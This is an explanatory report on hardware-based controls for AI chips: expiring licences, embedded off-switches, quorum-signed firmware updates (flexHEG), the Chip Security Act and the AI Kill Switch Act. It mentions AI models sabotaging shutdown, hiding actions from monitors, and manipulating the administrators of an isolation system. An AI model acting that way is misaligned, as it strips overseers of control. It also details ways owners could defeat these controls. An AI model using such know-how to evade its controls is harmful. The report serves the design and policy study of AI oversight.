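The off-switch in Petrie's 2025 paper is a dead man's switch, named after the handle that a train driver must keep holding. The chip works only while it has recent permission and stops if messages stop arriving, so its owner has every reason to let them through. If the chip instead stopped only when it received a signed off-signal, whoever holds it could block the signal by unplugging the network cable and, if the signal might arrive by radio, keeping the chip in a metal-lined room. The chip would keep working because it cannot distinguish a blocked order from no order.

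Issuers have similarly shortened the lives of website certificates. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuer can revoke if somebody steals the matching key. But browsers that checked for revocation usually accepted the certificate if no answer came, and an attacker able to impersonate a site could often block the answer. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, now offers some certificates that last about six days, so a stolen key soon becomes useless even if no revocation notice gets through.

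### A licence check in firmware

The CNAS report and a group led by Kulp had outlined expiring licences for AI chips, which they called offline licensing. Petrie's 2024 paper develops a minimal version that might run on existing accelerators after a firmware update. The chip needs no network connection, because its owner can request a licence by email and load it by hand.

Each licence is a small file containing a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), the identity of one chip and a licence number. The regulator signs the file. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up in just under eight days. The chip handles the licence as follows:

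1. After secure boot, it looks in its long-term memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any licence already used, grants a sensible amount and has the regulator's signature.
3. If no licence passes, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, it records the licence number as used and adds the cycles to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

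Petrie's design counts clock cycles because every AI chip can do so and because the count closely tracks how long a chip has been in use.

| Hardware feature | What could happen without it | Importance, according to Petrie |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | The owner installs altered firmware, or an old version with no licence check | High |
| Memory that the owner cannot rewrite | The owner uses one licence repeatedly, or gives many chips the same identity | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at each start-up |
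| Attestation of the firmware counter and of licence use | The regulator cannot tell whether old firmware still works or whether the owner is saving up licences | Medium |
| Several usage meters | The owner tampers with the only meter | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper response | Inspectors miss a physical attack | Medium |

Petrie infers from Nvidia's public description of the H100 that it has both features rated high. The chip's spare secure memory limits how short the licences can be, but the amount is unclear. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place to record used licences because the owner could copy its contents before loading a licence and restore them afterwards. Fuses avoid this problem but are limited in number. If each licence used one fuse, making 100 fuses last five years would require licences of at least 18 days. With 30 fuses, the minimum would be about two months.

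Owners could also stockpile licences. Petrie would like chips to hold several at once so that work isn't interrupted. But an owner with ten unused one-week licences could carry on for ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. Under the proposed remedy, the regulator would issue more licences only after the owner proved, through attestation, that it had used the earlier ones.

Getting the firmware onto chips already in use is a harder problem. An owner with an unrestricted chip gains nothing by restricting it. Petrie suggests legal compulsion, or making future purchases and warranties conditional on the update. These incentives could work on a large cloud company that expects to buy more chips, but a smuggler would ignore them. The firmware check is also open to physical attack, although Petrie expects such attacks to require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands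 of chips.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie's later design, the embedded off-switch, moves the licence check from firmware into the chip's circuits. It is a proposal for future accelerators, not an existing product. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would each control some essential part of the chip, and each block would follow these steps independently:

1. At power-on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the logic it controls does not work.
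2. The block generates a nonce, a random number intended for one use only. The owner passes it to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature, using a public key in mask ROM, and checks that the nonce matches. If both are correct, it adds a set amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
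6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its logic until it receives another licence.

Suppose a block generates the nonce 7314 and receives a licence for 1,000 operations. After the thousandth operation, it halts and generates a new nonce, 2098. If the owner submits the old licence again, the block rejects it because that licence is for 7314. The block therefore needs no permanent record of used licences.

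Real nonces would have 128 bits. Petrie puts the chance that a new one matches an earlier licence at about 10<sup>−25</sup>, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. The factors given in the paper multiply to 3.65 trillion, which makes the chance about ten times smaller.

The logic inside a block can be very simple, such as Petrie's example of a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. If even a few of these switches stopped working, the chip's results would be wrong, so an attacker would have to defeat nearly all the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. If a voltage glitch could defeat any one block 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of defeating 1,000 at once would be about 0.004%. Petrie mainly considers an attacker running a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion and trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips.

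That estimate depends on the blocks failing independently. A design flaw in the signature check could open every block that uses it, but not the blocks that Petrie would build without cryptography. In each of those blocks, the factory writes 10,000 secret bits into antifuses and gives the authority a copy. Each nonce specifies 50 positions, and a valid licence must contain the bits stored there.

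Each licence of this kind reveals up to 50 secret bits to the owner. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, which allows for monthly renewal and some restarts. Together they would reveal at most half the secret, so a forger would have to guess about 25 bits. That would take up to 33.5 million attempts, or roughly a year at one per second. Daily licences would reveal up to 18,250 bits in the first year. This is more than the secret contains, although some would be repeats, so this variant is unsuitable for short licences.

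Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, which is correct as a share of the chip's transistors. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 400 million of the chip's 80 billion transistors. Their share of the chip's area could differ somewhat, because some circuits pack more densely than others and the chip would need extra wiring to carry nonces and licences.

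### How long a licence should last

Suppose each licence lasts *T* days, chips run continuously, and renewal dates are evenly spread. If the authority adopts a stricter rule, each chip continues under its old licence until that licence expires, which takes *T*/2 days on average and *T* days at most.

If the authority cannot issue licences for *D* days, a share *D*/*T* of the chips, up to 100%, will halt by the end of the outage. A two-day outage with seven-day licences would halt 2/7 of the chips, or 29%.

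| Licence length | Average wait for a new rule | Longest wait | Chips halted after a two-day outage | Renewals per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100% | 365 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 29% | About 52 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | About 2% | About 4 |

With one-day licences, anyone who kept the authority offline for a day would halt every chip. With 90-day licences, a thief could use stolen chips for 45 days on average, provided the chips never lost power. That may be acceptable if the aim is to deter smuggling, since 90 days is only about 8% of a chip's three-year working life. But waiting up to 90 days for licences to expire is far too slow if a laboratory discovers that a common training method produces dangerous models.

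Petrie recommends licences that last days, giving the owner time to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier carrying a storage device. Seven days seems a sensible starting point for a scheme meant for emergencies.

Shorter licences also give the authority more signing to do, especially if every security block needs its own licence. The calculation behind Petrie's nonce estimate assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That is two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second. Weekly licences would reduce the rate to about 1,650 per second.

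The 29% figure can understate the lost work. A training job may use thousands of chips and stop when a few of them fail. If their licences expire on different days, almost any outage will interrupt the job unless there are spare chips. An operator would probably prefer to renew all the licences in a cluster together, because a two-day outage would then have only a 29% chance of halting the cluster.

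Renewing licences early protects against outages and delays new rules less than using long licences does. If chips renew when two days remain, and each new licence adds seven days, a two-day outage would halt no chips, but a new rule would take 5.5 days to apply on average, and nine at worst.

The authority must also make sure that renewal dates are spread out. In December 2018, a certificate in Ericsson's network software expired on all the affected equipment at the same time, cutting off mobile data for tens of millions of people using O2's network in Britain for most of a day.

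Licences are quicker to relax than to tighten, whatever the value of *T*. The authority can sign a more generous licence today, which the owner will willingly install, but a stricter condition, such as a minimum firmware version, has to wait until the current licence runs out. Most safety controls are better when they can be tightened faster than they can be relaxed. A short licence limits how long a mistaken relaxation can last, and the authority can also require several people to approve any increase in what a licence allows.

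### If nobody can sign

One message can restart a chip halted by an expired licence, but only while a signing key survives. If an attacker destroyed every signing key, all chips on seven-day licences would stop within a week. A chip that lost power would stop immediately, because its allowance would return to zero. The authority could not issue a replacement key, because the old public key is part of the silicon, so the chips would be permanently unusable even though their circuits were undamaged.

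The firmware design is easier to correct because it stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, so the manufacturer could sign a new version with a different key. But a thief with the manufacturer's key could do the same, or remove the licence check.

For the embedded off-switch, Petrie proposes encrypted backups of the keys in several distant places, strict physical access controls, and certified hardware security modules, devices that use a key without revealing it. Backups protect against loss but give a thief more places to steal the key from. To counter theft, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties, called a quorum, to cooperate to issue a licence.

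A well-chosen quorum can protect against both theft and destruction of the signing keys. Suppose a licence needs signatures from any three of five key holders. An attacker would have to steal three keys to issue licences, or destroy three to block them. If each key has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least three is about 1 in 100,000. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder, but losing any one key would disable every chip.

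Another possible safeguard is to sign emergency licences in advance and lock them away. This would work with the firmware design, whose licences need only a chip's identity and a licence number. It would not work with the main embedded design, which prevents owners from stockpiling licences by tying each one to a new random nonce. The authority can't sign a licence until that nonce exists.

A designer could instead make the chip unlock itself after, say, a year without contact. That would let honest owners use their chips again if the authority disappeared, but a smuggler could also unlock chips by waiting a year.

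### The dispute over remote disablement

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia designed for China under US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

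Nvidia denied this and, on 5 August, published its statement against backdoors and kill switches. The company argued that a built-in switch would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. The main precedent it cited was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. Officials were to have access to the chip's keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government eventually abandoned the idea.

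The CNAS report had argued the opposite in January 2024, saying that controls on chips need no secret monitoring or insecure backdoor. It said a government could openly require operating licences for chips in data centres, and that much of the necessary security technology was already in commercial use. Petrie adds that manufacturers might be able to sell licensed chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

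Nvidia's objection is strongest against a hidden switch that somebody can operate over a network. Offline licensing needs no network connection because the owner carries every message between the authority and the chip. The authority cannot send the chip a command or read its data. Publishing the design would let outside researchers look for flaws before the chips were sold, although a flaw they missed could still be permanent.

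The objection still applies to the authority itself. A hospital could buy a licensed accelerator, obey every rule and still lose the use of it because a foreign government refused to renew the licence. China's regulator would have good reason to worry about that even if the chip contained no backdoor. Publishing the design does not reduce this dependence. Giving the buyer's country a place in the quorum might, but only if the other members could not outvote it, and then that country could also protect a buyer who broke the rules.

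### Location reports and the Chip Security Act

Reporting a chip's location and disabling it are different powers, although the Chinese complaint raised both. In one common method of checking location, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the number was sent, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the signing key. If the chip does not answer, it keeps working, and the regulator only gains a reason to investigate. The regulator can use location reports to disable the chip only if it also controls something the chip needs, such as its next licence.

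The Chip Security Act is a US bill about the location and smuggling of chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office estimates that the bill would lead to about $12 million in federal spending through 2031, if Congress provides the money. The bill's supporters then sought to include it in the annual defence bill.

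Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered to the House defence bill in June, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China. It could be a periodic inspection, a statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, a location check like the one above, or another method the department considers good enough.

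Huizenga's text adds that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause would presumably cover offline licensing too, since that halts the chip. But it does not ban such mechanisms, and another provision leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. The text also does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips in the United States.

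The department would have 210 days to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms and a year to issue a final rule. It would have up to two years to assess stronger measures and then up to two more to require them, so these might not apply until four years after the bill became law. It could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, among other conditions.

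Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises these long deadlines and the word "periodic", which appears in both the March and June texts. If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can move the evidence beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about inspections is sound. In the March version, which Rehman quotes, the main requirement was verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text ties that requirement to the department's own recommendations instead.

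Industry has disagreed about whether location checks are feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him tracking was feasible. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

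Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Nvidia has since decided to require some customers outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a program that can show US government auditors where the chips are. The requirement applies to neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It is consistent with Nvidia's objection to kill switches, because the software as described reports on the chips but does not stop them.

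By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. The last approval came from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) dates his support to 3 December. Eastland's sources said the measure had changed little in the negotiations. But Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the bill, so the details in the June version could still change.

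### An order to the company

A separate bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), concerns AI models rather than chips. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry, *AI Kill Switch Act*.

Lieu's text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models from answering requests, cut off users and shut the models down. It covers a system if its development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, and if the company offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

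The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate. Under the bill, the department would also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving a service to an earlier version.

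Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and the department would check that it had done so. The government would have no switch of its own. The order is an off-signal, so it has the weakness that led Petrie to prefer permission that expires, but the government would know where to find the company and could fine it up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed. An order would be much less useful against a thief running a stolen copy of the model on hidden chips.

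Lieu's text requires the company to preserve the model's weights after an order, so the shutdown would be technically reversible. But the text sets no expiry date for an order and no separate procedure for lifting one after the danger has passed. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The order would remain in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

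## Rules that authorised parties can rewrite

A licence of the kind Petrie proposes determines whether a chip may run. A regulator may also want to limit what the chip runs, and to change those limits as AI develops. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal for chips that enforce rules and accept new ones only when enough members of a named group have signed them. The idea comes from the computer scientist David Dalrymple (davidad). Three reports commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, dated April 2025, describe a design that engineers would still have to develop.

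### A processor that checks the work

The first report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes two additions to an accelerator. A small computer called the guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside it. It can read and block the instructions and data that pass through. A protective enclosure surrounds both chips and reacts to physical interference.

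One possible rule is a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. These operations are easy to double-count because accelerators pass results back and forth. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, even though the two chips performed only 3,000 operations between them.

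Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by having each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data. The processor sends its full list of counts with each result, and the receiver keeps the higher figure for each chip. A's list then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

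A developer could also try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back in as ordinary data. The chips could therefore refuse large amounts of outside data until an auditor has vouched for it or a set time has passed. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a delay of three months, a model needing 10<sup>27</sup> would take ten stages with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and 30 months.)

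New rules can be signed and delivered quickly, but they can only restrict what the guarantee processor can measure. A chip cannot detect whether its user has malicious intent, and nobody can yet define the safety of an advanced model precisely enough for a chip to check it.

### Who can sign an update

Instead of one manufacturer's signature, a flexHEG device would require signatures from at least *k* of *n* approvers. Petrie and Aarne give the procedure as a short program:

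1. Compute a hash of the new firmware.
2. Take the next signature and look up its signer. Skip it if the signer is not on the approved list or has already been counted.
3. Check the signature against the hash, using that signer's public key. If it is valid, count the signer.
4. Accept the update as soon as the count reaches *k*. Reject it if the signatures run out first.

Suppose the approvers are A, B, C, D and E, and *k* is three. An update arrives with signatures from A (twice), B, F and C. The device ignores A's second signature and the one from F, who is not an approver, and accepts the update because A, B and C have signed it. If C had signed an earlier draft instead, C's signature would not match the hash, and the device would reject the update for having only two valid signers.

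This procedure does not check whether the firmware is the newest version, so the device also needs an anti-rollback counter. The procedure counts names on a list, so an organisation listed twice would have two votes.

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring approval from a supermajority to replace the whole system and from a smaller majority to change a number within a fixed range. With seven approvers, for example, new firmware might need five signatures, while changing the training limit to any value between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations might need four.

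An update can also change the list of approvers or the value of *k*. In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) asks for "a quorum to change the quorum", so that a scheme started by one or a few governments could admit others later without new hardware. But five of seven approvers could use the same power to remove the other two. The threshold for changing the approval rules should be at least as high as any threshold those rules contain. If four signatures were enough to lower the firmware threshold from five to four, four would be enough for any change.

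An earlier report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), lists the effects of changing the voters as an open question, along with faulty updates and stolen or deleted keys.

States would also care whether others could outvote them. A group with enough votes could approve a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. If an update needs *k* of *n* votes, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block it alone, which is three under a five-of-seven rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the number at *n* − *k*, which is one too few, but their conclusion that major states would insist on a veto still holds. Aarne and Petrie therefore concentrate on a small group of approvers who must all sign.

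Vetoes make hasty or self-serving rules less likely, but they also mean that a new safety rule passes only if the approver least worried about the risk agrees. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules could veto the fix and remain the only state not bound by them.

### Making an update bind

A valid set of signatures allows a device to accept new rules but does not make its owner install them. Suppose version 12 of the firmware permits training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the approvers then sign version 13, which permits only 10<sup>25</sup>. An operator who wants larger runs will keep version 12. This is a serious problem if the chips are supposed to enforce the rules, but not if the owner uses them only for attestation, because a verifier can refuse statements made under old rules.

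Petrie and Aarne's solution is an expiring licence that specifies a minimum firmware version. After signing version 13, the authority issues only licences that require version 13 or later. When the operator's current licence runs out, the chip loads the next one, compares the required version with its own and blocks the accelerator until the operator installs the update. The new rule takes effect within one licence period.

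If the licence counts clock cycles, the operator could save up the old, looser allowance by leaving chips idle. A tamper-resistant clock that measured calendar time would prevent this, provided the operator could not stop or slow it.

Aarne and Petrie consider putting the deadline in the firmware itself. Each version would work for a fixed period, perhaps a month at first and three months once the firmware had proved reliable. But if the approvers could not agree on the next version, every chip would eventually stop working. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version.

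This extension creates a loophole if it needs too few signatures. If any one approver could grant it, a state could vote for the stricter version 13, wait for its rivals to install it and secretly extend version 12 for its own data centres. Its chips could not detect that version 13 existed. The state could attest that its declared chips had been updated and claim that the others were lost in transit. It would be hard to prove that the state had signed no extension, since that would probably take evidence from every device holding a copy of its key. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but in a group of three, two members could then threaten to withhold an extension until the third gave in to their demands.

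If a scheme has no forced updates, its rules only loosen over time, because owners will install an update that gives them more freedom and ignore one that gives them less. This is the reverse of the tighten-only switches in operating systems. Aarne and Petrie can imagine a use for such a scheme after a serious AI accident, when governments might begin with very strict rules and add exceptions as they learned which work was safe. Even then, nobody could make owners install a fix for a security flaw.

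### Ten minutes or three months

The reports usually use three months as their example of an update interval. Dalrymple wants policies to change much more often, "like every 10 minutes maybe", so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. An isolated site could receive the new policies by broadcast through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

A new policy can be sent every ten minutes, but several governments can't study and sign new rules at that pace, day and night. They would have to delegate the decision to duty officers or software, or approve a set of emergency policies in advance. Advance approval seems safer, because whoever acts in the emergency can only choose among restrictions that all the governments have already examined.

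Short intervals between policy updates also have the same drawback as short licences. If chips stop when no policy arrives, a ten-minute fault in the broadcast halts them all. If they can run for another week without one, a hostile operator can block an emergency update for that long. Fast updates are therefore very useful when operators cooperate, but they bind uncooperative operators quickly only if everybody accepts frequent stoppages.

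### Rules that nobody can take away

Forced updates give the approvers a great deal of power over owners, who might have to install rules far stricter than those in force when they bought their chips. The flexHEG reports propose limiting this power with a baseline ruleset, a small set of permissions that the device would always accept and no later update could revoke. An owner whose licence or firmware expired could fall back on the baseline instead of losing all use of the chip.

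Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could allow any computation in a cluster that is too small to do much harm and has little communication with the outside. It could also allow workloads that authorities had signed as safe, such as running a specific model with its safeguards in place. In another version, from Petrie and Aarne, the accelerator would run at reduced performance. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. They think it would make states more willing to accept majority votes, although a major power would still object to being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

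The main objection, also made in the proposal, is that nobody can patch a security flaw in the baseline without the users' cooperation. This is particularly serious because any owner can reach the baseline by letting the current rules expire. Suppose the baseline allows clusters of 16 chips, and a bug lets many such clusters work together undetected. Every owner in the scheme could then train large models by letting their rules expire, and the owners most interested in doing so would be the least likely to install a patch.

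Signing a model as permanently safe carries a similar risk, because people may discover dangerous uses for it years later. Petrie and Aarne also find it hard to say how generous the baseline should be, since a high one leaves little for later rules to govern and a very low one hardly protects the owner. A plain limit on speed looks like the least risky choice, because the chip would not have to judge how large a cluster is or what work it is doing, and simpler code has fewer places for a flaw.

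Dalrymple would go further and let an update permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy. Governments could then promise, for example, never to make chips report back to them ("phoning home"). The first flexHEG report, which he co-wrote, concludes that this is most likely infeasible in early versions. It would require a formal language for rules, an exact definition of "phoning home" in that language, and a bottom layer of firmware that enforced the definition, could never be updated and had to be correct from the start. Even if all this worked, the people who make the rules could choose not to restrict themselves.

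### Abuse of the power to make rules

Aarne and Petrie accept that the governments running a global system for controlling computation might abuse it for their own ends. Several of their proposed safeguards are legal or political. Governments could commit to using the system only against real threats to international security, and write protections into national laws or constitutions. Aarne and Petrie also say that enforcement should apply only to specialised AI chips, never to personal devices. These commitments are worth having, but a government that controls the keys may also be able to change its own laws.

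Other safeguards depend on how the keys are shared. If a chip accepts a licence from any one of five major states, it stops only if all five refuse. A hostile government could not disable it alone, but any one of the five could still protect a rule-breaker.

The safest arrangement for owners is to use flexHEG only for verification, with no enforced rules. The owner would know what each check revealed and could refuse it, though other states might retaliate. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably also be more stable. If one side noticed the other cheating, it could immediately lift its own limits. Under enforced rules, its chips would still be restricted while the cheat built up a lead. However, a verification-only agreement could collapse very suddenly, since both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready to use.

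### Five of seven to relax, three to tighten

The choice of *k*, the number of administrators who must agree to a change, affects security. In Guillotine, a design by Mickens and colleagues for isolating dangerous models, the control console has seven administrators. Five must agree before the system relaxes a model's isolation, but three are enough to tighten it.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each administrator's key, independently of the others. The chance of holding exactly *i* of the seven keys is

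C(7, *i*) × 0.05<sup>*i*</sup> × 0.95<sup>7−*i*</sup>

where C(7, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* administrators from seven. Adding the results for five, six and seven keys gives the chance that the attacker can relax the isolation, about 0.000006. The last column of the table uses the same method for honest administrators who can't be reached, assuming a 10% chance for each.

| Signatures needed, out of seven | Chance that an attacker can give the order | Chance that absences block the order |
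|---|---|---|
| 3 (Guillotine's rule for tightening) | 0.0038 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| 5 (Guillotine's rule for relaxing) | 0.000006 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.0000001 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.0000000008 | 0.52 |

An attacker is over 600 times as likely to be able to force a tightening as a relaxation. The paper requires three signatures for every tightening, even to the level that destroys the equipment, for which a designer could reasonably require more.

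Absences would block a relaxation about 2.6% of the time, which is tolerable if the administrators can try again the next day. If all seven had to sign, absences would block it more than half the time.

The figure of 0.000006 holds only if the keys are compromised independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that one event exposes all seven keys, perhaps through a flaw in the security module that every administrator uses. The attacker's chance of relaxing the isolation then rises to just over 0.01, about 1,700 times the original figure. Even if the shared event had only a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would account for most of the risk, and adding more administrators would hardly help. Mickens and colleagues chose their thresholds partly because a malicious model might manipulate some of the administrators, but an argument that persuades one of them may well persuade the rest.

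The 2022 theft from the Ronin network shows how this happens. Ronin connected the online game Axie Infinity to the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four validators and could still sign for a fifth, because nobody had withdrawn its permission to do so when that arrangement ended. Attackers who broke into the company's systems therefore obtained five signatures and took cryptocurrency worth more than $500 million.

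In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without stealing any of the signers' keys. They tampered with the web interface the signers used, so it displayed a routine transfer while the signers approved something else. Approvers of chip firmware would face the same risk if they all relied on one company's tools to inspect an update. It helps if approvers have different employers and use separate devices, but each one also needs an independent way to see what they are signing.

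### Upgradeable smart contracts

The transaction that Bybit's signers approved replaced the program controlling their wallet. That program was a smart contract, which is code that runs on a blockchain such as Ethereum and often controls money. Nobody can alter a smart contract's code after its release, which is part of its appeal because users can read the terms and know they won't change.

Developers who want to make changes later use a second contract, called a proxy. Users send their requests to the proxy, which stores their data and the address of the contract containing the working code. To upgrade, an authorised account releases a new working contract and puts its address in the proxy, which changes the behaviour users get without changing the code of either existing contract.

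Contracts without this feature can fail permanently. In 2017, hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity depended on one shared program at a fixed address. A user gained control of the shared program and deleted it, apparently by accident. This froze ether worth about $150 million, because the owners could not direct their wallets to a new copy.

Only a small minority of Ethereum contracts are upgradeable. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) covered nearly 51 million contracts on Ethereum by September 2022. It classed 14.2% of them as proxies and found that 32.2% of the proxies allowed upgrades, which implies that about 4.6% of all the contracts were upgradeable. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) used a different detection method and put the share at 3% of 44 million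 contracts.

Very few owners ever used the power. Qasse and colleagues found upgrades in only 0.34% of the upgradeable contracts, or roughly 4,500. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) is consistent with this, reporting 4,692 chains of upgrades made through proxies after excluding contracts created by other contracts. Qasse and colleagues attribute the low rate to caution among developers. But about 90% of the contracts they examined had recorded only one transaction, usually their own creation, so most were probably never in real use. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about the contracts that hold large sums.

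Who holds the upgrade rights matters more to users than how often those rights are used. In 2022 Mehdi Salehi, Jeremy Clark and Mohammad Mannan examined 8,225 distinct upgradeable proxies and found that about half were each controlled by a single ordinary account, so one stolen key was enough to replace the code. Wallets that require several signatures controlled about 14%. The study counted a forgotten experiment and a major exchange equally, so its figures don't show how much money was exposed.

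Many of the larger projects make an approved upgrade public for a period, often two days, before it takes effect. This gives users time to study it and withdraw their money if they dislike it, and the rightful key holders may notice if someone has stolen their keys.

A delay before rule changes take effect also holds up repairs. In September 2021, an upgrade to the lending service Compound contained an error that paid some users far too many tokens. The developers could not switch the payments off, and a correction had to go through about a week of voting and waiting. Meanwhile, users could claim tokens worth tens of millions of dollars. To limit this problem, some projects let a small group pause a service immediately, while any other change has to wait.

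Chip designers could use that arrangement and delay only the updates that relax a rule. Delaying stricter rules would protect chip owners less than it protects users of a smart contract, who can withdraw their money before the change. Somebody who has bought 10,000 accelerators can't get the money back by objecting to an update.

### Storage that nobody can erase

Cloud storage companies let customers choose between a rule that privileged users can lift and one that nobody can. Amazon S3's Object Lock feature stops customers from deleting or overwriting a file before a chosen date. Companies use it to keep legal records and to protect backups from criminals who try to erase them before demanding a ransom.

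In governance mode, a user with a special permission can shorten the retention period or delete the file early. In compliance mode, nobody can do either, including the main administrator of the customer's account. Users can extend the period but cannot switch to governance mode. Compliance mode therefore works like a tighten-only switch that expires on a known date.

The stronger mode protects the files even from an intruder with full administrator rights, but it also prevents the customer from shortening a retention period set by mistake. If somebody enters ten years instead of ten days for 100 terabytes of data, the company will have to keep paying for the storage, which would cost $240,000 over the ten years at $20 per terabyte per month. The only way to stop paying earlier is to close the whole account, which also deletes everything else in it. Amazon therefore suggests testing retention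 periods in governance mode first.

US financial regulators used to require brokers who kept electronic records to store them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. In October 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission added an alternative, which lets brokers use ordinary storage if it keeps a complete record of every change and can recreate the original. This choice is similar to the one between enforcing rules on a chip and attesting to what the chip has done.

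Petrie and colleagues propose a "binding commitment" for AI chips, which is close to compliance mode. An owner would voluntarily place its chips under rules for a fixed period. Not even the owner could cancel the commitment, and others could verify that it was in force. For example, two rival developers might each agree to limit training for six months if the other did the same. If they also agreed to renew two months before the end, a developer that wanted to withdraw would have to reveal this while its chips were still restricted.

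## Shutdowns that need a manual reset and shutdowns that destroy

A developer who wanted to break a binding commitment could open the accelerator's casing and try to disconnect the part that enforces the signature rules. The chip can respond by shutting down, and its designer has to decide whether anyone should be able to restart it. Safety engineers have long made shutdowns easy to trigger and hard to undo.

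### The emergency stop

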